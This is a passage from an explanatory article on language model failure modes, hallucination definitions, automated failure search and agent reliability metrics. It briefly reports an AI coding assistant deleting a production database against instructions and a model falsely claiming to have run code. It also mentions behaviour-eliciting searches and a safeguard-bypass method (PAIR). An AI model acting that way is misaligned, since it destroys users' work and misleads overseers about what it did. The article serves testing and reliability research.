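# Language model failure modes, and how far robustness work can reduce the harm of hallucinations

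## What counts as a failure, a hallucination and robustness

A large language model is a computer program that produces text. People use these models to answer questions, summarise documents, write code and draft letters. The models make mistakes, far more often with some kinds of question, wording or setting than with others. Some of these mistakes are hallucinations, which are false statements that read just like true ones. Research on robustness tries to keep models correct across more of the conditions in which people use them. Researchers disagree about how much harm this work can prevent, partly because some hallucinations may always remain, and partly because most of the harm from a mistake occurs only when someone acts on it.

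### How a language model produces text

A model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, often with some randomness, which is one reason the same question can get different answers. It then adds the token to the text and runs the computation again, so a 200-word answer takes a few hundred steps. This process doesn't look up facts unless developers have added a tool that does so.

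The probabilities come from training, which has two stages. In the first, pretraining, developers run the model over an enormous collection of text and adjust its weights (the numbers inside it) so that it predicts the next token better. This takes weeks or months and tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 independent experts. The result is a base model, which can continue a text but does not yet behave as an assistant. OpenAI noted in *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) that the training text has no labels for true and false; the model gets only examples of fluent language.

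Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers train it further on example answers, then reward the outputs they want and penalise the ones they do not. The reward may come from human ratings or from an automatic check, for instance of whether a sum is correct. At this stage a model can pick up the habit of saying "I don't know" or of guessing. The public usually uses a system, meaning one or more models together with components such as a chat window, web search and filters. ChatGPT is a system, and GPT-5 is a model that has run inside it. Some remedies for error change the model, and others change only the rest of the system.

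### Failure modes

Since the middle of the last century, reliability engineers have used the term *failure mode* for the particular way a part fails, such as a valve sticking open or leaking. For language models, *ProbeLLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a failure case, which is one test question with a wrong answer, from a failure mode, "a recurring and structured pattern of failures" with a common mechanism. A verifier compares the model's answer to a question x with a reference answer y*(x). The questions whose answers it rejects form the set F of failure cases, and a failure mode is a subset M of F on which the model goes wrong in the same way. The grouping has to follow how the model fails, and topic is a poor guide to that. Two wrong answers about chemistry may have different causes, and one of them may share its cause, such as an overlooked "not", with a wrong answer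 about tax.

A collection of failures does not show how often the model succeeds on similar questions. It is therefore more useful to describe a failure mode as a class of questions or situations on which a model fails consistently. Anyone can then test the model on new questions from that class and count how often it fails.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model at the time, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January; the real date is in autumn. Each error is nearly useless by itself because it only lets someone correct one date. It is much more useful to know that the model invents birthdays for people about whom little has been written. Users then know which answers to distrust before they ask, testers know what to test, and developers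 know that the model needs to either look up the answer or decline to give one.

The same paper gives a second example, which calls for a different repair. Asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 returned 2 or 3 in ten trials, and models from two other companies did about as badly, with answers as high as 7. A few lines of code that count letters would help, but an encyclopedia would not, because the question already contains all the information needed.

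How much a given error rate matters also depends on whether the errors follow a pattern. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) study agents, which are systems that use tools to carry out tasks rather than only answering. They point out that accuracy alone cannot distinguish an agent that fails predictably on certain tasks from one that fails equally often but at random. An employer can give a person the tasks that the predictable agent fails, but somebody has to check all of the random agent's work.

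### Hallucination

Researchers have no settled definition of "hallucination". In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) audited papers with the word in their titles from five major conferences between 2021 and 2025. Only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of the 24 first authors they surveyed, 23 thought researchers should keep hallucination separate from expressed uncertainty, and four said their own work had done so.

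A workable definition of a hallucination is a statement that a model presents as fact but that is false or unsupported by the source it was meant to follow. If the right year is 1915, "I am not sure, but perhaps 1912" is an error but not a hallucination, because the reader can see that the answer is uncertain. Kim and colleagues make the same distinction because a confident wrong answer gives readers no cue to check it.

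Hallucinations come in two main kinds. A *factuality* hallucination contradicts a known fact about the world or invents one, according to the survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025). *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a claim that hunters wiped out the "Parisian Tiger" in 1885, though no such animal existed. A *faithfulness* hallucination departs from a source the model was supposed to follow. For example, an article reports that the American drug regulator approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, but the model writes in its summary that the regulator rejected it.

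An answer can be faithful to its source or factually true without being both. *Can LLMs Detect Intrinsic Hallucinations in Paraphrasing and Machine Translation?* (2025) counts any output that is inconsistent with its source as a faithfulness hallucination, even if the output is true. Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) illustrate the distinction in *HalluLens*, a test suite from researchers at Meta, with a document that places the 2024 Summer Olympics on Mars. If a user asks where the games took place according to the document, "Paris" is true but unfaithful, while "Mars" is faithful but false. Which property matters more depends on the task. A contract summary should be faithful to the contract, including its mistakes, while a patient who asks about a drug needs a true answer.

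Many papers use two older terms from research on summarisation and translation, where an *intrinsic* hallucination contradicts the source and an *extrinsic* one adds something the source can neither confirm nor refute. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) traces how these definitions shifted once models began to answer open questions without a source. Bang and colleagues now use "extrinsic" to mean inconsistent with the training data, and they do not count factual error alone as hallucination. For example, if a user asks in December 2024 about the latest Summer Olympics, a model whose training data end in September 2023 might answer Tokyo, which hosted the games in 2021. The answer is wrong but consistent with the training data, so under their definition it is a gap in the model's knowledge rather than a hallucination.

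Their reason is that the remedies differ. Declining to answer prevents invention but doesn't supply the current fact needed to correct an outdated one. That is a good reason for model builders to separate the two, but it matters much less to people relying on the answers. An outdated statement misleads them just as much as an invented one, and outsiders can rarely compare an answer with the training data. Where the concern is harm to the user, the Tokyo answer should count as a hallucination.

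Some authors prefer "confabulation" to "hallucination". The US National Institute of Standards and Technology lists the problem under that name, and both IBM's *AI Risk Atlas* (2025) and *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026) map their own categories to it. Clinicians use the word for false accounts that a patient gives to fill gaps in memory, without intending to deceive. That seems more accurate than "hallucination", which in people is a disorder of perception. Other alternatives are "fabrication", which about 40% of researchers chose in an earlier study that Kim and colleagues cite, and "bullshit", which some philosophers use.

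Kim and colleagues keep "hallucination" as the general term and use "confabulation" more narrowly, meaning a confident error that persists through every rewording of the question they try. If some rewording brings out the right answer, they call the error a "semantic illusion". They tested two small open models on trivia and other factual questions. Of the questions the models got wrong, 36% were classed as confabulations, 62% as semantic illusions and 2% as expressed uncertainty. When the researchers added an instruction inviting the model to say "I don't know", confabulations fell to 4% and expressed uncertainty rose to 32%. So the number of hallucinations in a test depends partly on whether the instructions invite the model to express uncertainty.

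### Robustness, calibration, abstention, coverage and grounding

*Robustness* is the degree to which a model stays correct when wording, context, topic or other conditions change. For example, Rabanser and colleagues say that an agent that correctly handles "cancel my subscription" should also handle "end my plan". They measure this kind of robustness by dividing accuracy on reworded instructions by accuracy on the originals, and they cap the ratio at 1. An agent that completes 80% of the original tasks and 60% of the reworded ones scores 0.75. The ratio means little without the accuracy, because an agent that completes only 20% of both scores 1.

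The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines robustness more broadly, as behaving safely in a wide range of circumstances, including under deliberate attack. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey, defines safety as not causing harm and robustness as remaining reliable under non-ideal conditions, and treats robustness as often necessary for safety but not sufficient. The narrower sense is better for asking whether robustness reduces harm, because a definition that included safety would make the answer yes by definition.

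*Calibration* is agreement between confidence and accuracy. If a model assigns 80% confidence to a hundred answers and eighty are right, it is well calibrated at that level. A well-calibrated model can still be wrong often, as when it is right half the time and assigns 50% confidence. Its confidence also may not help separate right answers from wrong ones. A model with 70% accuracy that assigns 70% confidence to every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores don't show which answers to check. Rabanser and colleagues therefore separately measure how well confidence distinguishes successes from failures, which they call *discrimination*.

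*Abstention* means declining to answer, for instance by saying "I don't know" when someone asks for a stranger's birthday. *Coverage* is the share of questions that a system does answer, so a system that declines 30 questions in 100 has a coverage of 70%. OpenAI's figures for two of its 2025 models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, show why both belong next to any accuracy score:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Coverage |
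|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 48% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 99% |

The o4-mini model has slightly higher accuracy, but it also gave nearly three times as many wrong answers. A *hallucination rate* is the number of false answers divided by a total, and that total needs to be stated every time. The 26% in the table is a share of all questions, while the same wrong answers make up 54% of the questions that the model attempted.

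*Grounding* means tying a statement to a source that exists and supports it, as when a customer-service system quotes the paragraph of the refund policy that supports its answer. A statement is not grounded if it cites a court ruling that doesn't exist or a real ruling about something else. A grounded statement repeats any errors in its source, as in the Olympics on Mars example. Systems often get sources through retrieval-augmented generation, in which they search the web or a company's files and give the model what they find before it answers.

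### From error to harm

The terms so far concern whether an answer is right and how one could tell, which is separate from how much harm a failure does. A success rate counts a formatting error and a deleted production database as one failure each. Rabanser and colleagues recall that Replit's coding assistant deleted such a database against instructions. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* treats "performs correctly" and "fails safely" as separate audits with separate methods, for much the same reason.

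The usual way to combine the two is to multiply. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines risk as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity, and Rabanser and colleagues take over a classical formula of that type, the chance of a violation times its expected severity. Reliability engineers often add a third factor, the chance that a failure escapes detection. Answers from a language model need that factor too, because a person or a program can still stop a wrong answer before anyone acts on it. An *uncaught error* is a wrong answer that nothing stops in time. This gives:

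**expected harm = number of answers used × share wrong × share of wrong answers not caught × average cost of an uncaught error**

"Used" covers every answer that someone would act on unless a check stopped it. Each later factor is conditional on the one before, so the third is a share of the wrong answers only, and the fourth is an average over the uncaught errors only. The product therefore equals the total harm from uncaught errors by definition. It is useful for showing which factor a given remedy affects.

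Training reduces the second factor, the share of answers that are wrong. Detection and checking act on the third, whether through a program that flags doubtful answers or an editor who looks up each citation. The choice of use affects the first and fourth. A hospital that lets a model draft appointment letters but not prescriptions reduces both the number of answers in use and the harm from a wrong one, without changing the model. A few remedies affect more than one factor. Grounding can lower the share of wrong answers and also gives the reader something to check them against. Abstention reduces the number of answers in use, and also the share that are wrong if the model declines questions it would have got wrong.

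The formula omits two important factors, the time people spend checking answers and the value lost when a system declines a question it could have answered. Rabanser and colleagues cite an Anthropic study of over 80,000 people in which unreliability, including the burden of verification, was the most frequent concern about AI. An average cost can also hide a rare disaster. Rabanser and colleagues keep their safety measure out of their overall reliability score because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1% would look fine on average. The factors in the formula can also affect each other. If readers check less because a model has become more accurate, they miss a larger share of its errors, so halving the errors removes less than half of the harm.

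## How researchers find and describe failure modes

For years researchers looked for failure modes mostly by hand. In CheckList, a method that Marco Tulio Ribeiro and colleagues published in 2020, testers list the abilities a language program should have, such as handling negation, and write templates that each produce many short tests. For example, a program that sorts reviews into positive and negative should label both "The food was not good" and "The service was not good" as negative. Other tests only check that a harmless change of wording does not change the answer. Hand-written tests cover only what their writers thought of. In 2022 Ethan Perez and colleagues had one language model write test questions for another, and used a classifier to pick out the bad replies. In *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* (2025), Li, Chowdhury and colleagues trained models to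 find prompts (the texts a user gives a model) that bring out a chosen behaviour.

Automatic tests soon produce more failures than anyone can read. In February 2026, Huang and colleagues released ProbeLLM, which they designed to find failures, sort them into patterns and describe each pattern.

### How ProbeLLM searches

ProbeLLM uses a generator that writes questions, a target model that answers them and a verifier that checks the answers. GPT-5.2 was both the generator and the verifier in the main experiments. The search starts from questions in five public test sets, which cover academic subjects, language understanding, short Python programs, everyday situations and common misconceptions.

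ProbeLLM builds two trees of questions. Each node holds a question the target model has already answered, along with the reference answer, the model's answer and the verdict. The "Macro" tree explores new topics. The software groups the questions tried so far by topic, picks a typical one from each group, and prompts the generator to write a question about something different from all of them. In the "Micro" tree, the generator changes a detail of an existing question, such as a name or a quantity, to test whether the failure recurs.

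The system has to decide where to spend its limited number of questions. For each node v it counts the questions N(v) that the generator has written below it and the number E(v) that the target got wrong. From a parent node u, it moves to the child v with the highest score:

**score(v) = E(v)/N(v) + β × √(ln N(u) / N(v))**

The fraction is the failure rate so far. The square root is large for a branch with few tries, and β sets its weight. If the generator has written 20 questions below the parent and β is 0.5, a branch with 6 failures in 10 tries scores 0.60 + 0.27 = 0.87, while a branch with 1 failure in 2 tries scores 0.50 + 0.61 = 1.11, so the search goes to the less explored branch next. If the target then answers most of the new questions there correctly, the branch's score drops and the search moves elsewhere. Game-playing programs have long used this rule, called Monte Carlo tree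 search, to divide their time among possible moves.

To check whether a model's answer is wrong, ProbeLLM needs a reference answer, which the generator can work out by searching the web or running Python code. If the code still fails after three retries, ProbeLLM discards the question. Because it needs a reference answer, ProbeLLM can test only questions that have a definite one. It can find errors in arithmetic or chemistry, but it can't yet tell whether a model gives poor advice on a difficult letter.

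### From failing questions to a description

To sort the failures, ProbeLLM converts each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. An embedding of the question alone would mostly group failures by topic. Huang and colleagues therefore have GPT-5.2 describe how the target model's answer differs from the reference answer, and embed this description together with the question.

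A clustering program looks for dense groups among these points and sets aside any that belong to no group. For each group, a language model receives a few failures from the centre and several from the edge. Each edge failure is paired with the most similar question that the target answered correctly. The language model then writes a short description of the failure mode.

Correct answers help researchers avoid describing a failure too broadly. For example, a model might miscount the days between two dates whenever 29 February falls between them. A reader who saw only the failures might conclude that the model can't count days. A correct answer to a near-identical question about March would narrow the problem to leap years.

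### Results on 12 models

Huang and colleagues ran 500 search steps on each of 12 models, 100 from each of five test sets. The models got between 31% and 90% of the generated questions wrong, depending on the model and the test set. Each question cost less than ten cents on average, so a full run on one model cost under $50.

Huang and colleagues compared ProbeLLM with two earlier methods on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. Across the five test sets, the model got 71% to 90% of ProbeLLM's questions wrong, compared with 38% to 67% for AutoDetect, which also looks for weaknesses, and 35% to 46% for PAIR. The comparison with PAIR means little, because PAIR is a method for getting past a model's safeguards, and Huang and colleagues include it only as a reference point.

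ProbeLLM also gave a more detailed picture of failures than the ordinary test sets did. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's failures on those sets formed 2 clusters averaging 114 failures each, while its failures under ProbeLLM formed 11 clusters of about 14. Across the 12 models, those with higher error rates had more clusters, which Huang and colleagues take to mean that weaker models fail in more ways. Part of this pattern probably arises because a model that fails more often in 500 steps gives the clustering program more points to group.

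In the five models for which Huang and colleagues report it, the clustering program left between 32% and 51% of the failures outside every cluster. The clusters also depend somewhat on the program's settings. Pairs of failures that shared a cluster under at least one setting did so, on average, under 55% to 82% of the settings, depending on the model. Huang and colleagues call this stable, but in the model with the lowest figure, these pairs were separated under nearly half of the settings on average. The exact number of failure modes found in a model is therefore best treated as approximate.

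Five annotators, all computer science students, checked samples of the output. When they saw four failures from one cluster and one from another, they picked out the odd one 93% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. They rated the written descriptions between 4.3 and 4.5 out of 5 for faithfulness to the failures, specificity and usefulness. The clusters therefore make sense to people, at least those with computer science training.

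### Training a model to ask the questions

ProbeLLM's generator stays the same throughout the search, and what the system learns about the target is stored in the tree. Jain, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision–Language Models using RL*, instead trained the questioner itself. Their targets were models that answer questions about pictures. For each of 1,000 photographs, a questioner writes questions, the target answers, and a verifier judges whether each question is valid and whether the answer is correct. The questioner's reward is:

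**reward = a × (new meaning + new opening) × valid × wrong − b × (1 − valid)**

Here "valid" and "wrong" are each 1 or 0, and a and b are fixed weights. "New meaning" is high when the question differs from earlier questions about the same picture that the target got wrong. "New opening" is 1 divided by one more than the number of earlier questions that began with the same two words. If a valid question that the target gets wrong has a new-meaning score of 0.6, it earns 1.6a when no earlier question used its opening and 0.7a when nine did.

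The trained questioner found failures more often than any method without this training. The target, a small model called Qwen2.5-VL-3B, got 47.6% of the questioner's valid questions wrong, compared with 39.9% of those from the best alternative. The questioner also tested 126 distinct skills, such as spotting damage or following a connection between parts, while the best alternative tested 109. These counts include skills on which the target often succeeded, so they are not counts of failure modes.

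Without the two novelty terms, the target's failure rate rose to 66.7%, but the questions covered only 108 skills. The questioner had converged on a few templates that reliably made the target fail, such as questions beginning "How many". Despite the higher failure rate, this result is less useful for learning a model's weaknesses. A search rewarded only for failures gains nothing by moving on from the first weakness it finds.

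### Searching for a named behaviour

Anthropic built a tool called Bloom to test whether a model ever shows a behaviour the developer has in mind. Bloom writes scenarios around that behaviour and has a model judge how strongly each response shows it. The largest public collection of such findings is *WeirdChat* (Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues, 2026), from the research lab Transluce. It catalogues more than 1,300 patterns, with over 175,000 annotated conversations. The team searched six open models for behaviours such as harmful advice, misinformation and false accounts of the model's own actions. One search method used access to the model's internals to gradually change prompts towards the behaviour, and the other generated and tried a very large number of prompts.

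In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) report that their search found prompts that make the open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B claim to have run code that it had not run, which is a hallucination in the sense used here. This falsehood is especially unhelpful because a programmer who reads that the code has passed its tests may well skip testing it. Kane and colleagues saw no sign of the behaviour with their own test prompts, so a tester with an ordinary set of questions would probably have missed it. The same search found no prompts that made Qwen lash out at the user or recommend hard drugs.

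When a search fails to find a behaviour, the behaviour may be absent or the search may not have been good enough. Kane and colleagues tried to distinguish these cases by training Qwen on open examples of each behaviour while allowing only a small part of the trainable weights to change. They expected a model to learn a behaviour more easily if it already tended towards it. With 5% of the trainable weights free to change, false claims about running code reached 64% of their level with all of those weights free. The other two behaviours reached 0%. These results agree with those of the search, but they cover only three behaviours in one model, and Kane and colleagues have not established how often their method misses a behaviour or raises a false alarm. The method also requires examples of the behaviour and doesn't reveal which prompts trigger it.

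### How often a failure occurs in ordinary use

None of these searches measures how often people will run into a failure. The failure rate in use is a sum over all kinds of question:

**failure rate in use = sum of (share of use × failure rate on that kind of question)**

A search can provide the last factor, how often the model fails when given such a prompt. Chowdhury and colleagues, for example, sampled many responses to the prompts they had found, and saw some behaviours in 1% of responses and others in almost all of them. But a search doesn't measure how often such prompts occur in actual use. If a model fails on half of these prompts, and one conversation in 100 contains one, then one conversation in 200 goes wrong. If only one in a million contains one, the figure is one in two million. The "elicitation rate" that Bloom reports has the same limitation, since it is a share of the scenarios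 that the tool generated.

The error rates from a search also depend on which model writes the questions. In another experiment by Huang and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash got 31% of the questions wrong when Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote them and 56% when the older Llama 3.3 70B did. Jain and colleagues found that Qwen3-VL-8B failed on 29% of the questions from a small trained questioner and 39% of those from a larger one. Each pair of results comes from the same target model, so none of these figures is a general failure rate for the model tested.

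To estimate a frequency, testers need a random sample from actual use. Suppose they draw n questions at random and the model gets every one right. If its true failure rate were r, the chance of this would be (1 − r)ⁿ. This chance shrinks quickly. With a failure rate of 1%, as *SignalCount* (2026), a paper on estimating counts of records, works out, a sample of 1,000 contains no case at all only about once in 23,000 draws. Setting the chance to 5% and solving for r gives:

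**r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n**

If a model completes n random trials without a failure, the "rule of three" gives 3/n as an upper bound on its failure rate with 95% confidence. The bound is 1% for 300 trials and 0.3% for 1,000. The exact calculation in *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) gives 299 trials for a 1% bound. A test without failures does not prove that the rate is zero. A model that fails on one in 200 questions has a 22% chance of completing 299 random trials without a failure.

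The rule of three assumes random, independent trials. An adaptive search chooses each question based on earlier answers, so its trials are neither random nor independent. A thousand search steps that find no failures may well be better evidence than a thousand random questions, because the search is designed to find failures, but they can't be used to calculate a 0.3% upper bound on the failure rate.

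The bound also holds only for the users whose questions were sampled. For example, a model might get every question about children's medicine doses wrong. In a general office where one question in 1,000 is about these doses, a random sample of 300 has a 74% chance of containing none of them. The testers would then correctly conclude that the model's failure rate in the office is below 1%. If a children's ward adopts the model because of that result, and 20% of the ward's questions are about doses, one answer in five will be wrong.

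Developers also want to know how likely they are to meet a failure mode they haven't seen yet. Biologists have a similar problem with undiscovered species. To estimate the chance that the next animal belongs to a new species, the classic Good–Turing method divides the number of species seen exactly once by the number of animals observed. If testers have looked at 500 sessions and 6 failure modes have each turned up once, the chance that the next session contains a new one is about 6/500, or 1.2%. In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) turned this idea into an upper bound that stays valid however often the developer checks it. A developer can therefore keep testing until the bound is low enough, which would invalidate an ordinary confidence interval. On records of real coding sessions, their bound was tighter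 than a simple Good–Turing one.

Their basic method still requires tasks drawn at random from those users will bring. An extension allows a different selection of tasks if the tester knows how it differs from real use, but there is usually no way to know this when a generator makes up questions as it goes along. The result also depends on what the developer counts as a new failure. One option they suggest is to call a failure new if the existing fixes would not have prevented it, which fits the practical purpose of a failure mode well.

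### When the verifying model is wrong

All these methods rely on a model to decide what counts as a failure. In ProbeLLM, the annotators always agreed with the verifier on whether an answer matched the reference, but they accepted only 94% of the reference answers as correct. A 6% error rate does little harm when the target is weak but distorts the results for a strong one. If 60 of 1,000 questions have a wrong reference answer, a target that fails on 75% of the questions produces 750 real failures and about 15 false ones, where it answers correctly but the reference is wrong. A target that fails on only 5% produces 50 real failures and about 57 false ones, so more than half of the weaknesses found in it would be due to errors in the reference answers.

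Llama 3.3 70B is a weaker model than Claude Sonnet 4.5, yet its questions produced higher error rates in all four target models that Huang and colleagues tested with both sets of questions. Llama may have written harder questions, but part of the difference may also be due to more of its reference answers being wrong.

A search for failures makes grading mistakes worse because it returns to wherever it has recorded failures. If the reference answer to one question rests on a misunderstanding, variants of that question are likely to share it, and the search produces a dense cluster that looks like a failure mode. Chowdhury and colleagues had this problem with their judge, which at first counted advice to put ice on the skin as encouragement to self-harm. They had people review the search results and revised the judge's instructions until its verdicts consistently matched the reviewers'.

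Jain and colleagues compared their automatic evaluator with human judgements and found 80% agreement on whether a question was valid and 75% on whether the target had failed. Some of the disagreement may come from the human judges, and errors that affect all methods equally would not change the ranking. But with a quarter of the verdicts on failure in dispute, the difference of about 8 percentage points between their questioner and the best alternative is less certain than it looks.

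### Testing a description on new questions

A good description should predict failures that nobody has seen yet. The high ratings for ProbeLLM's descriptions don't show that they can do this, because annotators compared each description only with failures from the cluster it was meant to explain, and a description can fit those perfectly but be wrong about the next question. Huang and colleagues also use a weak test in the mathematical argument for their search. They count a failure mode as confirmed if at least one more failure turns up among n variants of the original question. If the target fails on 20% of the variants, 10 variants are enough to find a failure 89% of the time. But if a model fails on 20% of all questions, this test would confirm failure modes just as often in areas where the model has no particular weakness.

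A fairer test compares new questions that the description covers with similar ones that it excludes. Someone who has seen only the description writes, say, 100 of each, and a person checks the reference answers. If the model fails on 60 of the first set and 10 of the second, the weakness is real and the description's boundary is roughly right. If the model fails on 60 in each set, the weakness is real but much broader than described. If it fails on 10 in each, the original cluster was probably an accident of the search or of the verifier.

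For a user, a cluster's label matters less than a result of this kind. One cluster that Huang and colleagues found in GPT-5.2 concerns hyperfine splitting, a fine detail in the spectra that chemists use to study molecules with unpaired electrons. A chemist who reads that label knows to be careful with the topic, but not how often the model gets it wrong or whether she can rely on the model for the rest of spectroscopy.

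## Measuring whether a model stays right when conditions change

A model can answer a question correctly and then get it wrong on another day or in another wording. To measure this, testers change something that should not affect the correct answer and count how often the model's right answers become wrong. Researchers call this a perturbation test.

A model should answer "Canberra" every time it is asked for the capital of Australia, even if the prompt changes. To test this, a tester can reword the question, reorder the answer options, mention that the user once went on holiday to Sydney, or ask for the answer in a format that software can read. The tester can also repeat the question unchanged.

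Rewording a question without changing its correct answer is harder than it looks. "Is this drug safe for children?" and "Is this drug safe for a toddler?" look similar but may have different answers. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reworded the instructions for models that grade other models' answers. Three annotators then rated whether pairs of these instructions described the same task, and the average score was 76 out of 100. The researchers count that as highly equivalent, but some pairs may have described slightly different tasks.

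### Average accuracy and accuracy in every wording

Average accuracy is the share of all answers that are right. Accuracy in every wording is the share of questions that the model gets right however the tester phrases them. Average accuracy can be much higher than accuracy in every wording. If a model answers 100 questions in four wordings each and gets 340 of the 400 answers right, its average accuracy is 85%. The 60 errors might fall on 35 questions, with one error each on 15 questions, two each on another 15 and three each on the other 5. The model would then get only 65 questions right in all four wordings, so its accuracy in every wording would be 65%.

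A model with the same 85% average could score anywhere from 40% to 85% on the stricter measure. It would score 40% if every wrong answer fell on a different question, and 85% if it got the same 15 questions wrong in every wording.

Someone who asks a question once, using one of these wordings at random, has an 85% chance of getting a right answer. The choice of wording makes no difference for 65% of the questions. Users can't easily solve this problem by learning to ask better. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (2026) describes an earlier benchmark, RobustAlpacaEval, on which even strong models did much worse with the worst wording of each request. It was often impossible to predict which wording that would be.

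A ratio of averages, such as the prompt robustness score of Rabanser and colleagues, can completely hide changes in the results on individual tasks. If an agent completes tasks 1 to 80 out of 100 with the original wording and tasks 21 to 100 with the new wording, it scores a perfect 1, although the result changed on 40 tasks.

### Failures that repeat and failures that do not

Repeated runs need a measure of their own, the share of tasks on which a system succeeds in all k runs. Researchers write it pass^k. The similar-looking pass@k counts a task as solved if at least one of the k runs succeeds, so it measures what a system can do at its best. If p is the chance that a system completes a given task on any one run, and the runs are independent:

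**success in all k runs = average over tasks of pᵏ**

Two agents can both have about 90% accuracy when tested once on each task but differ when each task is run eight times. An agent with a 90% chance of success on every task will succeed in all eight runs on about 43% of tasks (0.9⁸). An agent that always completes the same 90 tasks out of 100 and always fails the other 10 will succeed in all eight runs on 90%.

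The predictable agent fails on the same tasks each time, so running it again doesn't help. When the erratic agent fails, a second attempt will usually succeed, but that only helps if somebody notices the first failure. A company that uses the erratic agent for refunds may also treat two customers with identical claims differently.

Identical requests can produce different outputs. Sarkar (2026), in *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, asked eight open models to list the rules and conditions in a set of prompts, running each prompt two to five times. Most of the items were already marked, so the models mainly had to copy them. Even so, the runs did not all return the same set of items in 72% of the 127 combinations of prompt and model.

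Sarkar also tested the reliability of his model ranking by recalculating it many times with randomly redrawn sets of prompts. The least reproducible model stayed last in 99% of the draws, but the top model stayed first in only 68%. With just 22 prompts, the study could identify the least reproducible model but not the most reproducible one. The more reproducible models were also not reliably more accurate when compared with the correct structure. A model can repeat the same mistake every time, which is a risk for developers who train models to be consistent.

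### Has reliability kept up with accuracy?

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University made the broadest measurements of this kind. They tested agents built on 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The agents worked through 165 general assistant tasks from the GAIA benchmark, which involve web browsing and handling files, and 26 simulated airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench.

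The team ran each task five times, then tried five rewordings written by GPT-4o. In separate runs, they made the agents' tools fail with a probability of 20%, or changed details such as date formats and field names. After each task they asked the agent how confident it was, from 0 to 100. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* gives the results, averaged over both benchmarks:

| Measure | What it compares | Range across 15 agents |
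|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Tasks completed | 16.7% to 80.0% |
| Outcome consistency | Results of repeated runs | 0.55 to 0.87 |
| Fault robustness | Accuracy with failing tools and without | 0.81 to 1.00 |
| Environment robustness | Accuracy with changed formats and without | 0.82 to 1.00 |
| Prompt robustness | Accuracy with reworded tasks and without | 0.76 to 0.96 |
| Calibration | Stated confidence and success rate | 0.36 to 0.93 |
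| Discrimination | Confidence in successes and in failures | 0.54 to 0.75 |
| Overall reliability | Average of consistency, robustness and predictability | 0.69 to 0.87 |

Most agents coped well with broken tools, but rewording the instructions caused trouble for many of them. Rewording hurt performance more on GAIA than on τ-bench. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that this is because τ-bench's airline system allows only a few valid actions, so a slight misreading does little harm, whereas on the open web, where GAIA tasks take place, it can lead to a completely different search.

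Outcome consistency is the average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the share of runs that succeeded. A task scores 1 if every run ends the same way and 0 if half succeed. Over many runs, the erratic agent above would score about 0.64 and the predictable agent would score 1. An earlier version of the formula, since corrected, gave zero to every task with mixed results. A blog post by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan in *New Paper* gives a range of 30% to 75%, which dates from before the correction.

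The formula can also be used to estimate how many of an agent's failures would recur. The most accurate agent completed 80.0% of tasks with an outcome consistency of 0.85, which implies that roughly three in four of its failures would recur if it tried the same task again. If it were equally likely to fail at every task, only one in five would. Most of its errors are therefore the kind that a search for failure modes can find. Agents may be less consistent in real use, because the team turned off deliberate randomness for every model where that was possible.

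Rabanser and colleagues conclude that reliability has not risen as fast as accuracy. Over 24 months of releases, overall reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. Calibration improved noticeably. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

This comparison depends partly on how the scores work. The agent with 16.7% accuracy already has a reliability of 0.69, in part because an agent that fails every time counts as perfectly consistent, so reliability had much less room to rise than accuracy did. In their blog post, the researchers acknowledge that their choice of measures is partly subjective. They also acknowledge that a straight line through their results would reach full reliability in three years, but they don't expect that, because they think going from 99%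 to 99.9% will be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%.

The discrimination results are easier to interpret. Discrimination is the chance that an agent was more confident in a randomly chosen success than in a randomly chosen failure, so guessing gives 0.5. The most accurate agent scored 0.54. Its confidence hardly distinguishes the 20% of tasks it failed from the rest, so its owner would have to check nearly every task to find the failures.

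Flaws in a benchmark can distort these measures too. An agent that confidently gives a right answer looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24. Removing those tasks raised predictability scores for almost all agents. On GAIA, the team found that agents could get the correct answers from a stored file or from copies of the benchmark online, and blocked access to both.

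### Changing the conversation before the question

Earlier turns in a conversation can also change a model's answer. In *Knowledge After Collapse*, Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026) tested whether models keep to correct answers when a user contradicts them. They started with 1,500 factual questions and, for each model, kept only those it answered correctly in two different wordings, so that a lucky first answer would not count as knowledge. Of the eight small models they ran themselves, Llama 3.2 3B passed this check most often, but on only 313 questions.

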